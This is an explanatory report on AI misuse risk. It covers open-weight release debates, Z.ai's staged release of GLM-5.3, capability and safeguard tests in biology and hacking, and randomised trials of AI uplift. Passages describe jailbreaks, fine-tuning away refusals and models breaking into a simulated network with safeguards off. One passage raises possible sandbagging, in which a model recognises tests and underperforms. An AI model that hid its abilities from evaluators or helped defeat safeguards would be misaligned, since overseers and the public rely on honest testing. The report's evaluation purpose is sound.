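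Defenders of open release reply that holding a model back only delays the harm if a rival is about to publish an equally capable one. If a model would enable *r* extra attacks a month and an equivalent would appear in *t* months anyway, releasing it now adds about *r* × *t* attacks. With 100 extra attacks a month and a rival three months behind, release adds about 300 attacks, however many years people use the model.

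The argument that a rival will publish a comparable model within three months reasonably defends one developer's release, but it is a poor defense of all developers' releases taken together. The gap is only three months because the rival also intends to publish, and the rival can justify its own release in the same way. A three-month delay may also be useful if defenders spend it repairing their software.

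### The case against restricting open weights

Gomes doubts that restrictions on releasing weights are well targeted. Attackers can fine-tune away an open model's safeguards, which is the usual argument for restrictions, but Qi and colleagues did the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, which a ban on publishing weights would not affect. Gomes also notes that European rules identify the riskiest general-purpose models largely by the computing used to train them, whereas removing a model's refusals takes almost no computing.

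The other argument against restrictions is that they push people elsewhere. If developers in one country stop publishing weights, users can turn to foreign models, unofficial copies or providers that regulators can't reach, and the authorities see less than before. Gomes cites American export controls on AI chips as evidence. The US Department of Justice broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia processors, and DeepSeek built its R1 model in China despite the controls.

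This evidence shows that determined buyers get around restrictions, but it doesn't show that restrictions are useless. Smuggling takes effort and leads to arrests, and many would-be attackers are neither rich nor patient. The comparison with hosted fine-tuning also has limits, since OpenAI can inspect a customer's data, improve its checks and close the account. Gomes's point about foreign models is harder to answer, because American companies developed none of the open models in the table above, and an American law would not have stopped their release.

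Gomes worries mainly about restricting release without putting anything in its place. The paper proposes building controls into AI chips so that a chip could prove what it was running. An international body would oversee the system, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency oversees nuclear material. Nobody has shown that such controls work for the largest models, and older chips would not have them.

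Open weights also have benefits, including for security. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after safeguards made the leading American models decline to help. Z.ai also claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, some of them in Linux and other widely used software.

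Restricted models help defenders as well. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations to which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything comparable. Open release does more for defenders whom a company would not think to invite or whose urgent questions its filters would refuse. Whether open release makes software safer overall depends on whether people fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them, which a count of discovered flaws doesn't measure.

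Researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety work, such as studying a model's internal calculations, and AISI staff use open models for this. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims without asking permission. A clinic can run a model on its own computers and keep patients' records there. No provider can change or withdraw that model, which is useful to honest users but also makes a release dangerous.

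Open weights also spread power. Gomes cites research that found public cloud companies offered AI processors in only 30 countries. Most governments can't train an advanced model, but many could adapt a smaller open one to their own language and laws. Without open weights, they would depend on a few American and Chinese companies, which could raise prices or cut off access. These benefits don't undo the harm from any particular attack, and there is no agreed way to weigh a country's independence against a higher risk of ransomware.

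### Intermediate options and the release of GLM-5.3

A developer can give some people access to a model without publishing its weights. In a staged release, the developer admits a small group first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. It can host the model on its own computers while it decides whether to publish. It can also let approved researchers download the weights, but a single dishonest or careless researcher could then leak them. Casper and colleagues describe splitting the model so that the user's computer runs part of it and the developer keeps the rest. Running a model this way is slow, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part.

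Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, with hosted access before the weights. When it announced the model on 14 August 2026, it delayed the weights by two weeks and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. It then widened hosted access, and on 28 August it published the weights on Hugging Face after what it described as two weeks of additional safety evaluation.

Z.ai wrote in its model card that the model's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected" during the later stages of training. Axios reports that the company had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, so it can only have been surprised by how much the model learned. Even so, a developer that can misjudge its own model this much has good reason to host it for a while before releasing its weights.

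The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai protected its model by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is built into the weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model once the weights were public.

The licence for GLM-5.3 does little to prevent misuse, since a criminal would ignore it. According to *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the licence permits fine-tuning and commercial use. It requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model to others, so a smaller hosting company needs none.

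Z.ai's partners had two weeks to find and report flaws, and the company offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Anthropic had given defenders a longer head start, with access to Mythos Preview more than four months before GLM-5.3's weights appeared. A staged release also works as a safeguard only if a bad result at an early stage can stop the final release. Z.ai published the model on schedule even though it already knew that the model was unusually good at hacking.

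*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the companies' most capable hacking models, and that this requirement has no end date. Z.ai argues that this leaves a few companies in control of defensive tools that open-source developers and small security teams also need. Z.ai could have met part of that need, and kept its ability to ban attackers, by offering GLM-5.3 only on its own servers and approving small teams quickly. But those teams would then have had to send details of their unfixed flaws to Z.ai and trust the company not to cut off their access.

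## Tests of what models can do and what they refuse

Decisions about who may use a model and whether to publish its weights depend heavily on tests of the model. These tests need no human volunteers, so developers and outside laboratories can repeat them for every new model, often quickly. SecureBio received OpenAI's latest flagship model on 26 October 2026 and delivered its first findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

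### Questions, agent tasks and simulated networks

The simplest test is a list of questions with known answers. Testers can compare the model's scores with those of human experts, but the scores measure only knowledge and reasoning. In an agent task, the model gets a computer and other tools and has to produce something that works. In ReproBAIT, for example, agents rebuilt published biology software. For hacking, testers also build cyber ranges, simulated networks that the model must break into and move through by itself.

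Testers switch a model's safeguards off to measure what it can do, and leave them on to measure how well they prevent misuse. Results with safeguards off apply to anyone who gets past them, steals the weights or has permission to use a less restricted version. They are also a rough guide to what open-weight models, which people can download, may be able to do once they catch up. Results with safeguards on show what an ordinary customer could get.

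Refusing a harmful request is a success in a test of a model's safeguards, but in a test of ability, a refusal hides what the model can do. Counting refusals as wrong answers will make the model look less capable than it is, so SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its ability scores.

### Why weak effort understates ability

A tester can prove that a model can do a task by getting it to succeed once, but may miss an ability by giving up too soon. Suppose a model solves a task in one attempt out of 20. A tester who tries once will probably see it fail and may conclude that it cannot do the task. An attacker who tries 50 times has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent.

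Models do better with more attempts, more time, better tools and instructions that suit them. Testers call the work of finding these conditions elicitation. OpenAI advised SecureBio on how to get the best performance from its models, though SecureBio kept control of its own methods. An outside tester without such advice could easily underestimate a model and would not know by how much.

More troublingly, a model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety documentation, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had. Some of its biology scores also fell slightly, and Mowshowitz worries that sandbagging could be the reason, though this has not been established. SecureBio's own scores rose on some biology tests and fell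 on others, a pattern that ordinary differences between two models would also produce.

### Biology tests

The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio uses to compare models with human experts, covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives results for another AI model, states that the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which require the model to interpret an image. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions and excluded explicitly hazardous material. The test is meant to capture some of the tacit knowledge that textbooks leave out.

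Models had overtaken people on questions like these by August 2025, when OpenAI compared several models on a related set of 350 unpublished virology questions, also from SecureBio. All of them beat the human average of 40 per cent, and o3, then one of OpenAI's best models, scored highest. But on 108 questions about errors in published laboratory procedures, where o3 again scored highest, no model reached 42 per cent, the median score of 19 scientists with doctorates.

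By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored about 61 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6 per cent. It scored about the same on a revised version designed to make shortcuts harder, which matters because some multiple-choice biology tests have been easy to game. Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as GPT-6.2 Astra, and GPT-6 Astra was roughly three points behind.

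SecureBio found no sudden jump in biological ability between the two Astra models. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better on a test about human pathogens but worse on two others, one about molecular biology and one about highly specialised topics. A version without biological safeguards scored between 77.9 and 106.6 per cent on the ReproBAIT tasks, where 100 per cent means matching the original tool.

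OpenAI published its own assessment in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI uses separate biology tests for its High rating and for Critical, its top rating, and adds others for information only. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on the High tests and made a little progress on the Critical tests. OpenAI rated the model High in biology.

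Some newer tests are meant to measure scientific judgement rather than recall. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, in which the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have read the answers during training. But with only 21 results, a model that predicted 15 correctly could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 48 to 89 per cent.

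Another new test, EUREKA-Bench, measures whether a model can invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology. OpenAI grades each method's accuracy and novelty separately. The company uses harmless tasks because it thinks open-ended scientific creativity could lead to threats that are hard to anticipate. The test is only loosely related to actual misuse, since someone planning an attack may not need a new method.

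OpenAI also tested more directly whether the model could suggest new biological threats. Under strict security, it had two leading experts in pandemic science question a version of the model without safeguards. They used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker who lacked specialist knowledge and was still looking for ideas. They concluded that the model struggled to combine known concepts into creative or novel threats.

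This is reassuring about that sort of attacker, but less so about a trained biologist who would press the model harder. Outsiders also can't check the verdict, because OpenAI withheld the details to avoid drawing attention to harmful ideas. That was probably the right decision, but it means the public has to trust two experts whom OpenAI chose.

### Hacking tests and Zero Energy

Short hacking tasks no longer distinguish the best models very well. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates for that model and for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

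| Type of short task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

Small differences on short tasks can become large ones over a whole attack. A model that succeeded at each step 94 per cent of the time and could not retry would complete a 32-step attack in only 14 per cent of its runs. At 99 per cent per step, it would complete the attack in 72 per cent of them. Real agents can retry a failed step, so these figures are too low, but they help explain why the ability to carry out a whole attack can seem to appear suddenly.

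The AI Security Institute built a hard test of whole attacks and expected it to last. Its paper *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy with stronger security than the institute's earlier ranges. The designers had planted a weak route in those ranges for the model to find, but Zero Energy had none, so the model had to find a weakness that the designers had missed.

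The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute worked with the security firm SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security, reviewed the design. Two of the three models solved the network the first time the institute used it.

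| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time to succeed | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra stopped early because of an unrelated technical fault. The medians are a better guide to what an attacker could expect than GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which many headlines used and which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The medians are still alarming. Twelve successes in twelve runs would be unlikely if the model's true success rate under these conditions were below about 78 per cent, but they don't prove that it would always succeed.

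GPT-5.6 Sol's complete failure is harder to interpret. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI thinks the model might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different instructions. AISI also describes the whole exercise as "a floor, not a ceiling".

The institute was also impressed that both Astra models got in by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. Defenders can prepare for a model that only applies known techniques by fixing known weaknesses, but they can't fix weaknesses that nobody has found yet.

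In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a later version succeeded in six, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say exactly how much.

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' hacking safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching it. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways to break in.

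A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but their position was much like that of an attacker who had already gained a foothold. The result is therefore much better evidence of what models can do after a break-in than of whether they can break in. It still matters because criminals can get a foothold in other ways, such as phishing. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

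Irregular was more cautious about GPT-6 Astra. The model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but Irregular did not see it succeed against fully hardened ones. Irregular's and AISI's results may be compatible, because "hardened" can mean very different levels of protection and AISI's models started from inside the target. The results suggest that good security still gives a company some advantage.

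### Willingness to help

A capable model is less dangerous if it refuses to help. In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists from exploiting technology, piloted its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark by grading nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Four of the models were closed and 23 had open weights, including two that third parties had altered to remove their safeguards.

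The models fully refused 57 per cent of the time. In another 15 per cent of responses, they opened with a refusal or warning and then helped anyway. A grader who looked only at the opening words would have put the refusal rate at 72 per cent. About a third of responses gave real assistance beyond what the graders thought a web search would provide.

The two altered models complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests, as one would expect from the fine-tuning experiments. They also raised the average rate at which the group failed to refuse fully. If every model received the same number of requests, that rate was 43 per cent for all 27 models and about 39 per cent for the other 25.

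Among the unaltered models, the difference between hosted and open-weight models was less clear. Claude, which is hosted, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, followed closely by a model from the Chinese developer MiniMax. Only four closed models were tested, too few for a firm comparison. The ranking applies only to the models as their developers released them, and anyone can still remove Falcon3's refusals.

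The models were inconsistent about what they refused. They refused around 80 per cent of requests about explosives, but complied with about two-thirds of requests in some less obvious areas, such as planning and avoiding detection. Compliance also ranged from 17 to 42 per cent depending on the user's stated purpose. A model can't verify a stranger's purpose the way a provider can under trusted access.

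The pilot probably underestimates what a persistent user could get, because each request was a single message with no follow-up. It covered only 26 of the 152 types of misuse Tech Against Terrorism had identified, so the percentages could change a lot in a fuller test. As in the fine-tuning experiments, an answer that looks useful to a grader may not work in practice. Tech Against Terrorism publicly argues for more testing of this kind, so it has some interest in showing that the problem is serious.

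### How hard hosted safeguards are to defeat

Asking a model once for something harmful is a weak test of its safeguards, because a malicious user can try to get around a refusal with a method known as a jailbreak. Specialist testers therefore look for jailbreaks and record how much time, how much skill and how many attempts it takes to find them. They look especially for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, because an attacker who has one doesn't need to find a new one for each request. The developer can then fix the weaknesses and let the testers try again.

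OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's collection of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, if attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average for one success, up from between two and three.

More failed attempts also give the provider more chances to notice the attacker. Suppose the provider detects one failed attempt in ten and bans the user straight away. An attacker would then have an 87 per cent chance of succeeding before being caught at GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal rate, and a 48 per cent chance at GPT-6 Astra's. Resold accounts would let the attacker start again after each ban.

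These figures come from a fixed set of attacks that OpenAI chose, and real attackers will look for new ones. Resistance can also decline, so OpenAI retests its models with known jailbreaks to make sure that old weaknesses have not returned. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol at first resisted jailbreaks less well than before, and that OpenAI adjusted what they would refuse.

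SecureBio found a similar lapse by switching off one layer of protection at a time. Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous sequences, and SecureBio tests whether a model will help someone evade that screening. The table shows how often different versions of GPT-6.2 Astra refused to help.

| Version tested | Trained refusals | Biology filters around the model | Requests refused |
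|---|---|---|---|
| Full safeguards | Present | On | 100% |
| Early version without filters | Present | Off | 2.1% |
| Repaired version without filters | Present | Off | 100% |
| No biological safeguards | Removed | Off | 0% |

Customers would not have noticed anything wrong with the early version, because the filters blocked every request whenever they were on. But the model would have refused almost nothing to anyone who got past the filters or had permission to work without them. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request even without filters. With all biological safeguards removed, GPT-6.2 Astra still scored 69.8 per cent on the evasion task, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8 per cent.

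OpenAI fixed the refusals after SecureBio reported the problem. Testing only the finished product would have produced a perfect score, so this case is strong evidence for letting outsiders test versions that the public never sees.

Safeguards also have to allow legitimate work. A test made up only of harmful requests can't check this, because a model that refused everything would pass. SecureBio therefore uses BioTIER, a test that includes both hazardous and harmless biology questions. OpenAI tries to limit disruption to honest users by applying stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk.

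### Materials, hands-on work, defenders and users

None of the biology tests require the model or its user to obtain materials, equipment or a place to work, which a real attacker would have to do without attracting attention. OpenAI's closest test of physical work was a simulation by Sequitur Research, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and run laboratory work on three harmless organisms that would have taken several weeks outside the simulation. The model operated simulated instruments, handled samples, interpreted data and recovered from mistakes without human guidance.

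The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, which few malicious actors have. A simulated experiment can also go wrong only in ways its programmers thought to include, whereas Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed in a real laboratory for reasons experts still debate. OpenAI has not yet decided what score would be worrying. The test may be most relevant to automated laboratories, where a model could instruct machines directly and the attacker's manual skill would matter less.

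Hacking tests are much closer to real attacks, because a simulated network runs on real computers and the attack needs no physical materials. The biggest difference is that the tests have no defenders. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours to complete Zero Energy, and in that time an alert security team could disconnect a machine or change passwords. The model might also have tried harder to avoid detection if getting caught had carried a penalty. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra avoided detection only about half the time, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it had improved at breaking in.

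A malicious user may also be unable to get the same performance from a model as a professional tester. Someone who knows little virology may not know what to ask or recognise a bad answer. A model that scores 61 per cent on hard virology questions gets about two in five wrong. If a project depended on ten such answers, and each had an independent 61 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten were right would be less than 1 per cent. An expert could catch some of the errors, while a beginner might discover them only after weeks of failed work, if at all.

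The user's skill matters less when the model does the work. In Zero Energy, the models received only a high-level goal and found their own way through the network, so if no safeguards intervened, a user might need to do little more than choose a target and pay for the model's use. For biology, trials with human participants are a better way to find out how much of a model's knowledge a beginner can use.

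## Controlled trials of how much AI helps people

A model can do well on a virology test and still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. Researchers measure how much AI helps people by giving two groups the same work, letting only one group use AI, and comparing the results. These trials take far longer than tests of the model alone, so there are few of them. The largest one used models from 2025.

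### How a trial measures uplift

People who choose to use AI may, for example, be more patient or better with computers than people who don't, and might have done better anyway. Researchers therefore decide at random which participants get AI. Apart from the AI, the groups then differ only by luck, and statisticians can work out how large a difference luck could plausibly produce. A result is statistically significant if luck alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

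Both groups normally have internet access, and the difference between their results is the uplift from AI. If the comparison group had no internet access, the measured uplift would include the benefit of facts that participants could have found with a search engine.

Researchers can compare the share of the AI group that succeeds, *p*₁, with the share of the control group that does, *p*₀, by reporting the difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀, or the ratio, *p*₁/*p*₀. A rise from 5 to 10 per cent and a rise from 50 to 55 per cent are both gains of 5 percentage points, but only the first doubles the number of successes. The ratio matters more for expected harm, because doubling the chance of success doubles the expected harm from the same number of attempts. However, the ratio is harder to measure when successes are rare, because one or two lucky participants can change it a great deal.

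The choice of task also affects what a trial can detect. If most people can complete the task with the internet alone, AI has little room to improve their results, and if nobody can complete it even with AI, the trial will miss small gains. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers name the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison instead of referring loosely to "human uplift studies".

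The early studies tested only planning. In 2024 OpenAI and RAND, an American research organisation, each compared people planning biological attacks with and without a language model, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from using the model.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest trial of hands-on biology took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to AI and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. Each person worked independently in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

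The five tasks used harmless substitutes to mimic parts of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, had to work out which supplies they needed, and could try as often as they liked.

The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Firewalls blocked the other group from using chatbots and AI search summaries. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before the assignment. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from, but participants inevitably knew their own group, which may have affected how hard they tried.

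Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The trial had only nine successes, but its results still make a large benefit from AI very unlikely for these people and these models. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the internet group to finish, a gap of 15 percentage points. The results are compatible with a true difference anywhere from about 10 points in the internet group's favour to about 7 points in the AI group's favour.

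The trial can't rule out that AI doubled the completion rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had planned for far more people to finish.

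The separate tasks are more informative because more people completed them. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a statistically significant difference. But excluding people who dropped out partly undoes the random assignment, because AI may have affected who stayed. Testing several tasks also makes it more likely that at least one will show an impressive result by chance.

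Hong and colleagues fitted a single statistical model to the data from all five tasks. They estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that there was about an 85 per cent probability that it helped at all. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they registered in advance.

Even a modest gain per task could compound over a project. If three tasks each became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, independently, the chance of completing all three would rise 2.9-fold. The completion rates show no sign of such an effect, and 2.9 lies just outside the interval for the three core tasks, though smaller compounding gains remain possible.

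People with AI also got further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers recorded, a larger share of people with AI than without it reached the step. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.

A real attacker would face problems that the trial left out, including obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and study in the evenings, which the participants were not allowed to do.

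### The wrong advice behind many failures

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis of the Active Site result by SecureBio and RAND. It complicates the conclusion many readers drew from the result, that beginners lack tacit knowledge. The researchers read the AI users' conversations and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose materials and a method that could work together, a problem they could solve entirely on a screen.

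The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many of them had requested several candidates, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

| AI group in the DNA task | People |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used a workable combination in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
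| Succeeded | 12 |

So 31 of the 60 people would have failed in their last attempt however skilful they were. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 did. That is 41 per cent, about twice the 21 per cent calculated from the original count of 56. If all 60 had used a workable approach and succeeded at the same rate, there would have been about 25 successes. That estimate is probably too high, because people who recognised good advice may also have been more careful at the bench.

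Wrong advice from the models therefore explains part of the failure, but it doesn't fully explain why AI users did no better than the internet group. The internet group may have made just as many wrong choices without a chatbot. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates. Still, the DNA task was the only one of the five in which the AI group succeeded less often, so bad advice may have offset help that the models gave elsewhere.

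Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift, though only a trial could show whether beginners would follow the better advice.

### A pilot at Los Alamos

The results of a much smaller study at first looked more favourable to AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, none with laboratory experience, to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. The work took about three days. Five of the participants could use OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet.

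On the first attempt, three of the five people in the AI group succeeded, compared with one of the five in the internet group. If AI made no difference, random assignment would still put at least three of the four successful people in the AI group about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the reported totals were four of five in the AI group and three of five in the internet group, although the description of the internet group's attempts adds up to only two successes. Experts also helped people who were stuck, so the second-attempt results partly reflect the experts' help.

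The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. In preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT that used sound and video kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but its answers were so long that people lost time reading them.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that researchers should record in detail where people get stuck and worry less about statistical significance. This is sensible advice for understanding how AI helps. But a government deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release also needs to know how large the effect is, which a study of ten people cannot show.

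### Biology questions on a screen

AI helps novices a great deal when the work consists of answering questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems. The study was run jointly by SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers. Participants had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest problems, and those with AI could consult several models.

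With AI, novices' accuracy rose roughly three and a half-fold, from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. The headline figure of 4.16 times (interval 2.63 to 6.87) is higher because it is an odds ratio, which slightly exaggerates the difference.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 per cent with the internet alone and 27.7 per cent with AI, while experts without AI scored 22.2 per cent. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to them.

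The models often scored higher on their own than novices did using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, novices with AI scored 25.3 per cent, while models alone scored 49.2 per cent. Some participants evidently asked poor questions or overruled good answers. Novices with AI beat every model working alone on one very hard general exam, but a few participants had found its questions posted online.

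AI gave novices no clear benefit on a long virology problem. They scored 53.4 per cent with AI and 58.2 per cent without it. The organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the hardest part of the work, finding the right source. If so, some of the uplift elsewhere came from faster searching. This result is less reliable than the others because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions and models sometimes refused to help.

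The study was only partly a randomised trial. Ten people without a scientific background answered most of the questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. Comparing each person with themselves is a sound method, but ten people is a small sample. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical training and could program, usually did one coding problem each, either with AI or without it.

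Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 per cent of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly hinder misuse. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because a participant who never mentioned a refusal may not have asked for anything that a model would refuse.

### A trial of hacking

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a hacking trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND gave 157 people three attack chains, each a series of steps that make up a complete attack. Half the participants could use AI, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

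Most of the measured effects on completing a whole chain were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical experience. Almost no one completed the harder chains, with or without AI, so those results provide little evidence about its effect.

Novices gained the most from AI on the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills, more motivation to continue, or both. This could matter for misuse even if AI didn't help with the later steps, because someone who would have given up after an hour might keep going.

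Among participants who finished a chain, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but neither result was statistically significant. These figures may understate the gain in speed, because AI could have helped slower people finish who would otherwise not have been counted.

The participants used models with working safeguards, unlike the participants in the Active Site trial. Half of the AI users had a request refused, and 40 per cent of those users had to try at least three more times to get an answer. Someone using an altered open-weight model would lose less time to refusals.

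These results quickly became dated because the strongest models can now take over a simulated company network by themselves. A trial of how well AI coaches people therefore measures only part of what AI adds to hacking.

### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation is that AI can supply knowledge but not manual skill. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because watching someone perform a technique makes it easier to copy. Professional scientists report a similar limit. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory than elsewhere.

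Manual skill can't be the whole explanation, because the hacking trial took place entirely on computers and also found mostly insignificant effects. Hacking and laboratory work both involve a long series of steps, and failure at any one can end the attempt. If a person has a 40 per cent chance at each of three independent tasks and AI raises it to 50 per cent, the chance of completing all three rises from 6.4 to 12.5 per cent. In groups as small as Active Site's, that would mean about five successes without AI and ten with it, a difference that a trial would often fail to detect. Zhang and colleagues marked each problem separately, so a gain on one showed up regardless of how people did on the next.

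Errors also matter more in a long project than in a quiz, where a wrong answer loses one mark. A wrong choice of materials can waste all the work that follows, especially if a beginner doesn't notice it.

Many participants also used the models poorly. Two-fifths of the AI users in the Active Site trial never uploaded a photograph, though a picture of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. People who used AI heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI users came to think less of the models' help, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

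The Active Site and Scale AI studies both offered o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and the hacking trial used models of about the same generation, so the age of the models does not explain why these trials disagree. Their age does matter to anyone who wants to apply the results at the end of 2026.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) suggests that such results may date quickly. In this pilot, researchers randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models released in 2026 and gave them eight hours to make a piece of AI training software run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6, released only months earlier, achieved in eight. The task was unrelated to misuse, and a pilot can easily overstate an effect.

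A co-author of the Active Site trial writes for METR that developers released four new leading models while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The co-author proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests that developers run on every model still predict what people can do. Between trials, developers would release models based on the quick tests and tighten the safeguards if a trial later found a problem. That would work for hosted models but not for open-weight models.

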